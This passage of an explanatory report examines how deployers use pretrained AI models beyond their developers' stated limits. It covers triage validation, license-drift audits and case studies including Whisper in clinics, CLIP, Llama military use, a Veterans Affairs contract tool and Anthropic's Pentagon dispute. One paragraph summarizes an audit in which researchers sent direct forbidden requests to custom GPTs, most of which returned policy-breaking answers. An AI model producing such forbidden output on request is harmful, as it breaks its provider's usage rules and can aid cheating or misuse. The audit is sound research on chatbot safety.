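| The 299 urgent messages from the original test | Run each one ten times, with the first run as the formal test | A miss on the first run |
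| Stored routine messages | Run them again | Flags on 10% or more |
| Recent messages | Run both versions and label the disagreements | More misses by the new version than by the old |
| Silent trial | Run the new version unseen for two weeks | More alerts than nurses can answer in 30 minutes |

The first three tests need no new labels. The extra runs help because a model's answers to the same message can vary. If the old version flagged a message ten times out of ten and the new one flags it six times, the new version has become less reliable on that message even if it passed the formal test.

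Suppose physicians find four urgent messages among the disagreements, three missed only by the new version and one missed only by the old. Under their rule, the clinics stop the upgrade, even though a split at least this unfavorable to the new version would occur 31% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The clinics can then look at the three messages the new version missed, adjust the prompt and test it on different messages.

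They can't keep testing until the system passes. If they responded to a single miss among the 299 by testing 174 more urgent messages and allowing one miss in total, a system that misses exactly 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they want a second attempt, they have to allow for it in the original plan.

A paired comparison doesn't reveal urgent messages that both versions miss. Small losses can also add up. If each upgrade raises the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points, three upgrades raise it from 0.5% to 1.1%. The clinics therefore need to run a full validation from time to time and keep their fallback ready in case no replacement passes.

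### Monitoring without knowing the right answers

After release, nobody routinely checks whether each label was right. Banks can often compare a model's predictions with later losses, but a hospital may not learn that a patient's message waited too long, because the patient may recover, go to another hospital or never complain.

**Sampled review** gives the most direct evidence. Physicians could read 500 randomly chosen messages a month from the routine pile. If the system missed 1% of urgent messages, they would find about one miss every nine months. If the miss rate rose to 10%, they would have a 66% chance of finding at least one in a month. They would therefore notice a rise that large fairly quickly but could overlook a rise from 1% to 2% for years.

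**Proxy signals** are measurements, such as the number of alerts, that might change when errors do. A system that catches 99% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones raises about 21 alerts a day from 300 messages, and the number typically varies by four or five. If it began missing 20% of urgent messages, it would raise only about one fewer alert a day, which is too small a drop to notice given that variation.

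The model's confidence isn't a dependable signal either. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied which answers from small open-weight models turn from right to wrong after an update. On a broad multiple-choice test, when they considered only questions the old version had answered correctly, using low confidence as the warning sign ranked a new error as riskier than another answer 82% to 85% of the time. When they didn't know which old answers were right, as in normal use, the figure was only 59% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

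The clinics can also use the morning rerun of a fixed set of messages as a signal by counting changed labels, a statistic that *RADE* (2026) recommends for comparing versions. They first need to know how often labels change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2023 ChatGPT study, repeated runs of the same version gave different results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

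**Incident reports** can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but staff and patients report only some of them. The clinics could also look for patients who went to an emergency department within two days of sending a message marked routine. Some of those emergencies would have been impossible to foresee from the message, so a physician would have to read each one.

All of this depends on keeping the original messages. If the clinics keep only the labels, they can't investigate a complaint, correct a wrong label or run the same messages through the next version of the model. AI scribes raise the same problem. One supplier, Nabla, deletes the audio needed to check a note. Deletion protects patients' privacy, so a reasonable compromise is to keep only the test set, a random sample of later messages and every message involved in an incident, with names removed and access restricted.

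### When people change how they use the system

Nurses may read the routine pile less carefully after months without finding anything urgent. In the earlier example, the system put about 16 urgent messages a year in that pile, and nurses overlooked nine. If they began to overlook 90%, they would miss about 14 a year, even though the model's miss rate stayed the same. Repeating the planted-message test every month would reveal the change.

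Use can also spread in steps that each seem like a minor change from the last. One clinic leaves the sorter on over the weekend, when no nurse is there to call within 30 minutes. Another uses it for children because it has worked well for adults. A receptionist then starts telling patients that their problem isn't urgent, based on the sorter's output. Staff are now using the sorter to give medical reassurance, which nobody tested it for.

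The software can prevent some of this by sending messages straight to a person when they come from children, are in Spanish or arrive outside office hours. It can't monitor what the receptionist says on the phone, so the clinics also need someone who regularly asks staff how they use the labels and has the authority to stop a new use until the clinics have tested it. Some new uses will deserve approval, and the existing evidence may support part of the argument for them. For weekend messages, the clinics might find that patients write much as they do on weekdays and that the main thing missing is a nurse to answer the alerts.

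## Large-scale evidence on whether use limits are passed on

The clinics can ask their own staff how they use the message sorter, but researchers can't ask every organization that uses a pretrained model. They instead study what they can see from outside, such as license files, public chatbots and the figures that providers publish. This evidence is relevant to three separate questions.

| Question | What would answer it | What researchers have mostly measured |
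|---|---|---|
| Do integrators pass the limit on? | The terms that accompany each product | License labels and files in public software |
| Do deployers read it? | A record of what people looked at before choosing a model | What a few people say they read |
| Do deployers obey it? | What they do with the model, and what they would have done without the limit | What public chatbots answer, and how many accounts providers ban |

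Suppose a developer forbids medical triage without human review, and the software company leaves this limit out of its contract with the clinics. The clinics might still have a nurse read every message because it seems prudent, and so comply with a limit they never received. Other clinics might receive the limit and ignore it when they are short of nurses.

### The license-drift audit

The largest study of whether integrators pass on use limits is *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face up to April 22, 2025. They then searched public software on GitHub for the names of 9,112 of the more popular models, and found them in 1,164,743 Python files from 136,375 repositories.

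A model's name in a file doesn't prove that the software uses the model, since the name may appear only in a comment. The researchers therefore analyzed the structure of each file and looked for about 11,000 code patterns that run a model. This confirmed the use of 6,999 models. The paper gives the same number of repositories before and after the check, so it is unclear how many the check removed.

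The researchers grouped licenses by their requirements. For each category, they looked at the links from models with those licenses to applications. The category's retention rate is the share of these links where the application's license is in the same category as the model's.

| Model's license | Main demand | Retention in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning license | Often, avoid certain uses and pass the terms on | 0.4% |
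| Share-alike | Share modified versions on the same terms | 1.7% |
| Noncommercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Copyleft | Keep derived works under the same license | 25.3% |
| Permissive | Preserve the license and copyright notice | 91.9% |

Use restrictions are mostly in the machine-learning licenses, and only about one link in 250 kept that category.

Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether each application's license was compatible with the model's. Of 362,424 links where both licenses were known, 128,568 (35.5%) had an application license that dropped restrictive terms or otherwise conflicted with the model's license. In 109,214 of these, the model had a machine-learning license and the application had a permissive one. If those links didn't count as conflicts, the rate would be 5.3%. Two existing compatibility tables, which were not built around machine-learning licenses, gave rates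 of 3.2% and 1.1% for links from models to applications.

Counting these links is reasonable because machine-learning licenses commonly require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's own code has a different license. But many applications contain no copy of the model and download it from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers may have meant the license on GitHub to cover only their own code, and it is debatable whether they have distributed the model.

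A dropped license also doesn't show that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. A spelling corrector may omit the license's ban on surveillance but do no surveillance. Including the license doesn't show compliance either, since a surveillance company could include a full copy with a product the license forbids.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the same group, found a similar loss in 232,270 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. A machine-learning license was kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known license that used StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, 314 dropped its machine-learning license. The rise from 0.4% in the earlier study to 4.2% isn't evidence of improvement, because the later study covered only models that declare their training data, about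 7% of those on Hugging Face, and counted a model once for each of its datasets.

Use limits can disappear before a model reaches any application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models, found that licenses tend to become more permissive as people adapt one model into another, sometimes in apparent violation of the original terms. Model cards also get shorter from one generation to the next. An integrator who starts from an adapted model may therefore not see the original limits or the reasons for them.

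### Permissive licenses as a comparison

Developers might drop use restrictions to escape them, or because they neglect license terms of every kind. Permissive licenses can help distinguish these explanations, because developers gain little by omitting the license text and copyright notice that these licenses require.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. The chains, traced in February 2026, covered 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of them, all three parts carried one of three common permissive licenses. They then searched those parts for the text that the licenses require.

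| | Number examined | Full license text | License text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full text of their declared license. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations, only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice.

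Even when a model had both, integrators passed the notice on in only 121 of 2,104 links from such models to applications (5.75%). Neglect is the most plausible explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the loss of use restrictions too. The design of the websites may be part of the cause. Developers on GitHub usually add a license file, while those on Hugging Face usually just name the license in the model card.

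The audit searched for files by name, which finds about 94% of what a full scan would, so missed files can't explain such large gaps. A bigger limitation is that the researchers could trace only public software and models with declared training data, and the developers of those models may be more or less careful than others.

### Whether people read the limits

Many models have no stated limits. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found documentation of risks for only 2.2% of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Popular models tend to be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the model cards for 18 popular models and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

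Evidence on readers comes from much smaller samples. In Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), eight people, including a lawyer, two engineers and a research intern, ranked the sections of a model card by which they would look at first. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second. This is encouraging, but people may give limitations a higher priority in a study than they would when choosing a model under a deadline.

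*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes hour-long interviews with analysts. The researchers aimed to recruit 20 people, half of whom rarely or never wrote code. They asked participants what documentation they used and had them compare an interactive model card with an ordinary one. Such interviews can help explain why someone finds a card confusing, but they can't measure how often deployers open one.

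Download counts don't show this either, since a program can download a model by name without anyone visiting its page. Hugging Face could presumably count page visits, but a visitor may copy the sample code at the top and never reach the limitations.

### Audits of custom chatbots

OpenAI lets people configure ChatGPT with their own instructions, documents and connections to other services, and publish the resulting chatbots, called GPTs, in its GPT Store. This gives researchers a rare chance to test many deployments against one provider's written policy, but they disagree widely about how many GPTs break it.

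*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 potentially risky GPTs and, according to Shen, Shen and colleagues in *GPTRACKER*, manually identified eight that people were misusing. *GPTRACKER* collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024 by searching the store for 10,000 common English words. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts for signs of a forbidden purpose. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and agreed that 2,051 broke the rules.

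In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) talked to the chatbots instead. They searched for GPTs about romance, cybersecurity and academic work, then sent five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs. A language model judged the answers, and a GPT failed if any of its answers was bad.

| Audit | GPTs | What counted as a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* | 1,000 potentially risky ones | Misuse that researchers found by hand | 0.8% |
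| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 from a broad search | A forbidden purpose visible in the public description | 0.3% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 on three chosen topics | At least one forbidden answer out of five | 58.7% |

None of these figures is the share of GPTs that people use against OpenAI's rules. Shen and colleagues could easily miss a chatbot with an innocent description. They also left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on these had become unclear. A GPT that offered diagnoses would therefore not have counted, even though fitness matters most in that kind of use.

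The 58.7% figure mainly reflects how the underlying model behaves. Rodriguez and colleagues reran 688 of their request sets on ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4, now an old model. The custom GPTs had failed on 382 of these sets (55.5%), and ChatGPT failed on 362 (52.6%). One GPT advertised for searching and summarizing documents wrote a whole university essay on request. This shows that it could help a student cheat, but not that its builder intended this or that any student used it that way.

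The romantic GPTs are better evidence that builders ignored a limit. OpenAI prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so a chatbot presented as a girlfriend broke the rule by its purpose, and 98.0% of the romantic GPTs failed. Only 7.4% failed in cybersecurity, where a violation depended more on the particular request.

Some violations are visible in how builders connect a chatbot to other services, so finding them doesn't depend on what a tester asks. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 such connections. Several connections collected sensitive information such as passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.

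OpenAI can see more than these researchers could, including the instructions that builders write, but many GPTs that violated its policies came down only after outsiders reported them. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later. When Rodriguez and colleagues reported theirs by email, OpenAI asked them to fill in a form for each GPT, which they considered unfeasible. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were gone. Builders can't see users' conversations, so they have little chance of noticing when people use a GPT for something it wasn't meant for.

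### What providers report

Companies that host their own models can best see how customers use them, but they publish few figures that help show whether use limits are passed on. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

This sixteenfold increase doesn't measure how much customers' compliance changed, because Anthropic may also have had more users or detected more violations. In 2025 the description of the figures referred only to the usage policy, but it now includes the terms of service and the rules on which countries people may use Claude from. Some bans were also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

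Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by type of use. One spammer might open thousands of accounts and a hospital that used Claude for an unsuitable task might have only one, so the total is almost useless for estimating how many organizations go beyond the stated limits.

According to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI combines automated detection with user reports and human review, and can restrict accounts or individual GPTs. Its figures on *Trust & transparency* include 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. These figures are very important for other reasons, but they have little to do with whether a deployer chose a suitable model.

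OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and GPTs, among other services, but only for users in the European Union. It doesn't cover the paid interface that companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. One piece of content can count several times if OpenAI takes several actions on it, and OpenAI records warnings as suspensions. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or periods.

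Providers also can't see what happens to a model's output after it leaves their servers. If the clinics used a hosted model, the developer might be able to see patients' messages and the labels they received, but not whether a nurse read the messages labeled routine, so it couldn't distinguish supervised from unsupervised triage. Developers of open-weight models usually see even less. Chae and colleagues note that these developers often have no practical way to monitor or detect what people do with their models.

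### How to measure obedience directly

Organizations that follow a use limit often leave no evidence that can be counted. Suppose 100 hospitals consider a model whose card advises against using it for diagnosis. Ninety read the warning and choose another product, and ten use the model for diagnosis anyway. An audit of deployments would find only those ten, wrongly suggesting that every hospital ignored the limit. It might miss even those ten, because hospitals and banks rarely publish their internal software.

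A better study would sample organizations instead of deployments. Researchers could draw a random sample of hospitals from a complete list and examine every AI system that each had considered in the past year, including those it rejected. They would need the model card and terms as they stood on the day of each decision. Two reviewers could independently judge whether each planned use fell within the limits, and record cases where the wording was too vague to tell. With 385 independent decisions, the margin of error would be at most 5 percentage points. Decisions by the same hospital are not independent, so the study would need more than 385.

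This would show how often organizations stay within the limits, but not whether the limits influence them. A hospital that never wanted to use a model for surveillance would comply with a ban on surveillance without being influenced by it. To measure influence, a website such as Hugging Face could show a prominent notice about an excluded use to a random half of the organizations that download a model. The others would see only the ordinary model card. Researchers would later check what each organization had built.

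If 30% of organizations went ahead with the excluded use without the notice and 20% did so with it, a study with about 300 in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting honest access to organizations would be harder than finding enough of them. Those that ignore limits have the most reason to refuse, and those that agree may behave better because they know someone will check. A regulator that can demand records could avoid the first problem, and could reduce the second by examining decisions organizations made before they knew about the study.

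## Documented uses beyond stated limits

The five cases below involve a speech recognition model, an image model and several language models. They can show how people justified going beyond a developer's stated limits and what followed, but not how often organizations do so.

### Whisper in clinics

OpenAI recommends against using Whisper, its speech recognition model, in high-risk domains. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024, in the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool to write up patients' visits. Nabla, which built the tool, estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

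It is debatable whether Nabla broke a limit. OpenAI told the trade publication Healthcare IT News that its usage policies prohibit some high-stakes decision-making with Whisper on its paid service, while the model card for the open version only makes recommendations (Andrea Fox, *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). Nabla had trained its own version, so it presumably started from the open one. A transcript also isn't a decision, although a doctor may later base one on it.

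The main worry was that Whisper sometimes produces text that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings through OpenAI's paid Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings averaged 10 seconds and came from interviews with a control group and people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because they would have missed invented text that was identical in both runs.

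Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false website address. Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of clips of people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. It was more likely in clips with longer stretches without speech.

A 15-minute visit contains 90 stretches of 10 seconds. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, 72% of visits would have some (1 − 0.986^90). This isn't an estimate for clinics, because real visits differ from these interviews, but it helps explain how a researcher quoted by Burke and Schellmann could find invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. Schellmann also co-wrote the 2024 study, so the news report doesn't independently confirm it.

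OpenAI's service improved quickly. In December 2023, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips, a drop far too large to be chance. Five other companies' services invented none on the same clips, but the researchers had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other services may have failed on other clips.

### Nabla's defense

Replying to the news report two days later, Nabla (2024) accepted that Whisper invents text and said this was why it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software also splits each draft note into facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and patient information. The clinician then reviews the note soon after the visit.

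If the speech model transcribes a sentence that nobody said, the automatic check will miss it, because a note that repeats the sentence will match the transcript. Finding the error requires the recording, which Nabla's tool erased. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla answered that keeping every recording would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. The company let clinicians save individual recordings if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

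The remaining safeguard was the clinician's memory. A doctor would probably notice an invented sentence about a murder but might overlook a plausible dose. Nabla also said that clinicians had never reported invented text as a significant issue in 9 million visits, but clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

In 2023, Nabla compared its fine-tuned versions of Whisper with Microsoft's Azure service. Its best version got 19.6% of English medical terms wrong, against 21.9% for Azure, and 13.4% of French ones, against 26.0%. These early tests didn't directly address whether a model invents sentences during silences, which it can do even if it recognizes medical terms well.

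After the news report, Nabla (2024) ran a more relevant test. It used its model on the 187 clips from the study, and reviewers found no invented text. This is good evidence that retraining had removed those particular failures. But the retrained model might fail on other clips, and the recordings were short interview answers, not medical visits. Even in a random sample, finding no failures in 187 clips would rule out only failure rates above 1.6% with 95% confidence, which is higher than Whisper's original rate of 1.4%.

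Better evidence came from a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which began nine days after the news report. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, use a Microsoft product, or write notes as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group. Physicians reported that both products "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies, and there was one mild adverse event. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns.

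The trial tested the finished product with real patients, which a test of the speech model alone can't do. But its main outcome was time, and surveys of physicians would miss any errors the physicians overlooked. It also took place at a single academic medical center, after clinicians elsewhere had already used the tool in millions of visits.

### Whisper and Nabla since then

Whisper large-v3, the version OpenAI released in November 2023, still writes text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 301,317 recordings without speech. Three later studies tried to fix the problem. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination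 Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) fine-tuned the model.

| Study | Recordings without speech | Share with invented text | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | 40.3% | |
| Aparin and colleagues | A mixed test set | 86.9% | 27.3% |
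| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 environmental sounds | 44.3% | 8.4% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of an empty room's background sound | 61.9% | 2.4% |

Nearly all the earlier clips contained speech and these contain none, so these rates don't mean that Whisper has become worse since 2023. The rates also depend on the sounds and on what researchers count. Zolkepli found that the model produced at least a punctuation mark on all 42 clips.

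Integrators can prevent many of these errors without changing Whisper. Barański and colleagues added other sounds to speech recordings and found signs of invented text in about 21% of the transcripts. When they used separate software to remove the parts without speech before transcription, the figure fell to 0.2%.

Training a speech model to ignore noise can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version that other developers had trained this way. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that people said, compared with 69.8% for the original. In a clinic, leaving out "I'm allergic to penicillin" could be as dangerous as inventing a drug. Hospitals also need to test with different speakers, because *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that six popular speech systems all did worse for people with aphasia.

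It is unclear whether Nabla still uses a model derived from Whisper. In July, Nabla (2026) announced a dictation app that runs its own speech models on Mac computers, but it did not identify the models' origin. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), which summarizes Nabla's November 2025 model card, lists an average accuracy of 95%, mandatory human review, and weekly audits in which about 5% of findings concern risks such as invented or missing information. It doesn't specify what the auditors count, so a hospital can't use the 5% to work out what share of notes is faulty.

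A hospital should ask Nabla which speech model it uses and how often that model invents text when transcribing recordings of real visits. Nabla gives similar advice in *What Is a Model Card?* (2026), which tells healthcare organizations that a model card doesn't replace their own checks.

### CLIP in image generators and photo search

OpenAI's model card for CLIP, its 2021 model for matching text with images, still describes every deployed use as "currently" out of scope. OpenAI's Hugging Face page for one version listed 6,420,782 downloads in a month in mid-2026. Downloads include research and automated tests, so they don't show how many products use the model.

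Some well-known products use CLIP, as its license permits. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, used a version of CLIP to turn a written request into numbers that guided the picture. Stability AI sold access to the generator through its DreamStudio service. Immich, which stores photos on a personal server, has used a smaller version of CLIP to find pictures that match a typed phrase.

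OpenAI had good reason to be cautious in 2021, because CLIP's errors in sorting faces depended heavily on the labels. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP sort 10,000 photos of faces, then repeated the test with the label "child" added. The table shows the share of photos that CLIP put in a crime-related or animal category.

| Age of person in photo | Without the label "child" | With it |
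|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Adding one label removed most of the errors for young children but hardly changed the results for people in their twenties. CLIP's accuracy at recognizing celebrities also fell as the number of labels grew, from 59.2% with 100 names to 43.3% with 1,000.

These results still apply to anyone who uses this version of CLIP to classify people, because the model hasn't changed. They are less informative about image generators, which don't use CLIP to choose from a list of labels. A generator could still inherit biased associations from CLIP. In another of the researchers' tests, low-confidence labels for photos of members of Congress included "nanny" for women and "prisoner" for men. A generator's developer would have to test its pictures to find out whether such associations affect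 them.

Photo search can't meet OpenAI's condition of testing with a fixed set of categories, because users can type anything. But if someone searches a family album for "beach" and gets a picture of a desert, they lose a few seconds. A security system that labels a visitor "suspicious person" could do serious harm. OpenAI's advice to test each use is sound, but ruling out all deployment is too broad to help a developer tell these two uses apart.

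### Llama and military work

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of open-weight language models, prohibited military uses and espionage. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early version of Llama to process intelligence and answer military questions. The researchers, some of whom worked at institutions under the Chinese army's main research academy, called the resulting model ChatBIT.

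The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They didn't explain how they measured this, and it was unclear whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Meta objected to the purpose and the user, so documenting the score well would not have resolved its objection. It called any use by the Chinese army unauthorized, but it had no practical way to take back a model that anyone could copy. Meta also argued that one outdated version of Llama mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

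In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024), Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. It argued that this would support US security and help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Meta later extended the permission to several US allies.

Meta's exception changed who could use Llama for military work, but it provided no evidence that the model did that work well. One use Meta described was a project by the software company Oracle to summarize aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Oracle would still need to show that the summaries didn't leave out necessary repairs.

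### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In March 2025, a US government software engineer used a language model to help decide which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. He had no background in health care or government, and he finished the first version of the tool on his second day on the job. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code and the list, the tool labeled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning the department could do without them.

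ProPublica didn't identify any use limit set by a developer that the tool had broken. Lavingia stated the clearest limit afterward, saying, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

He justified the approach by citing a presidential order that gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, which he considered too little time to read some 90,000 of them by hand. He also said no contract was terminated without human review. The department put the number of contracts at 76,000 and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

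The tool mistakenly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or some $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases. ProPublica analyzed the tool's instructions and found that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The tool marked a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, as unnecessary despite finding no information about the contract's purpose.

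Each step of a fitness-for-purpose argument was missing or weak:

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Define the use | The instructions didn't define terms such as "necessary consultant" or explain how to judge whether a price was reasonable |
| See what the developer says | ProPublica reported no sign that anyone had consulted OpenAI's documentation |
| Weigh inherited evidence | Lavingia used an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it |
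| Test locally | ProPublica described no comparison with experts' decisions on a sample of contracts |
| Monitor | Lavingia said staff corrected the contract values, but the only clarifications in the instructions that dealt with past errors were for contracts the tool had failed to flag |

The last weakness matters especially because it made errors more likely in one direction. If people correct a tool only when it flags too little, it will tend to flag more and more contracts, including ones the department needs.

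A basic test would have been feasible even with the deadline. Contracting staff could have read a random 100 of the 2,000 flagged contracts and estimated the share of wrong flags to within about 10 percentage points. At half an hour per contract, this would have taken 50 hours, which ten people could have finished in a day.

Human review could have made a poor first screen acceptable only if reviewers had the time and information to reject its suggestions. Before Lavingia arrived, an internal email had told staff to justify keeping a contract in no more than 255 characters. It isn't known how much time reviewers spent on his list. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's lack of openness gave no reason to trust its checks.

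ProPublica confirmed that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. A contract's presence on the list doesn't prove that the tool caused its cancellation, since reviewers may have had other reasons. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

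### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense differs from the other cases because the deployer openly rejected the developer's limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any such restrictions.

Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI systems weren't reliable enough to control weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Better evidence of reliability could in principle remove that objection. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not change his view.

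The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it did not intend to use the model in either of the ways Anthropic feared, but that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. Elected officials and the law already set limits on the military, and a supplier that could object during an operation might put soldiers at risk. Anthropic's supporters could reply that laws written before such systems existed may permit unsafe uses, and that a company is free to choose what it sells.

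The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defense work. Two courts then reached different conclusions about designations made under different laws:

- In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional because it was retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

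On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The security concern is real for deployers, because a developer may be able to change or restrict a model they depend on. But requiring a fixed version or choosing another supplier wouldn't show whether the model is fit for a particular military task, and the court rulings don't settle that either. Even if the government wins, the military will still need evidence that Claude is reliable enough for each use.

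### Ignored, answered and contested limits

| Case | How people treated the limit |
|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Ignored, as far as the public record shows |
| CLIP in products | Often ignored, though the blanket limit covers some low-risk uses |
| Nabla | Partly answered with evidence, most of it after widespread use had begun |
| Claude in the military | Openly contested |
| Llama in US defense work | Changed by the developer |
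| Veterans Affairs | No stated limit identified, and little evidence of fitness |

The Veterans Affairs tool may not have broken any developer's rule, but it had the weakest evidence for its use. Searching family photos with CLIP goes against OpenAI's model card but may work well enough for the people who do it. Checking whether a deployer has followed the stated limits is therefore a poor substitute for examining the deployer's argument that the model is fit for the task.
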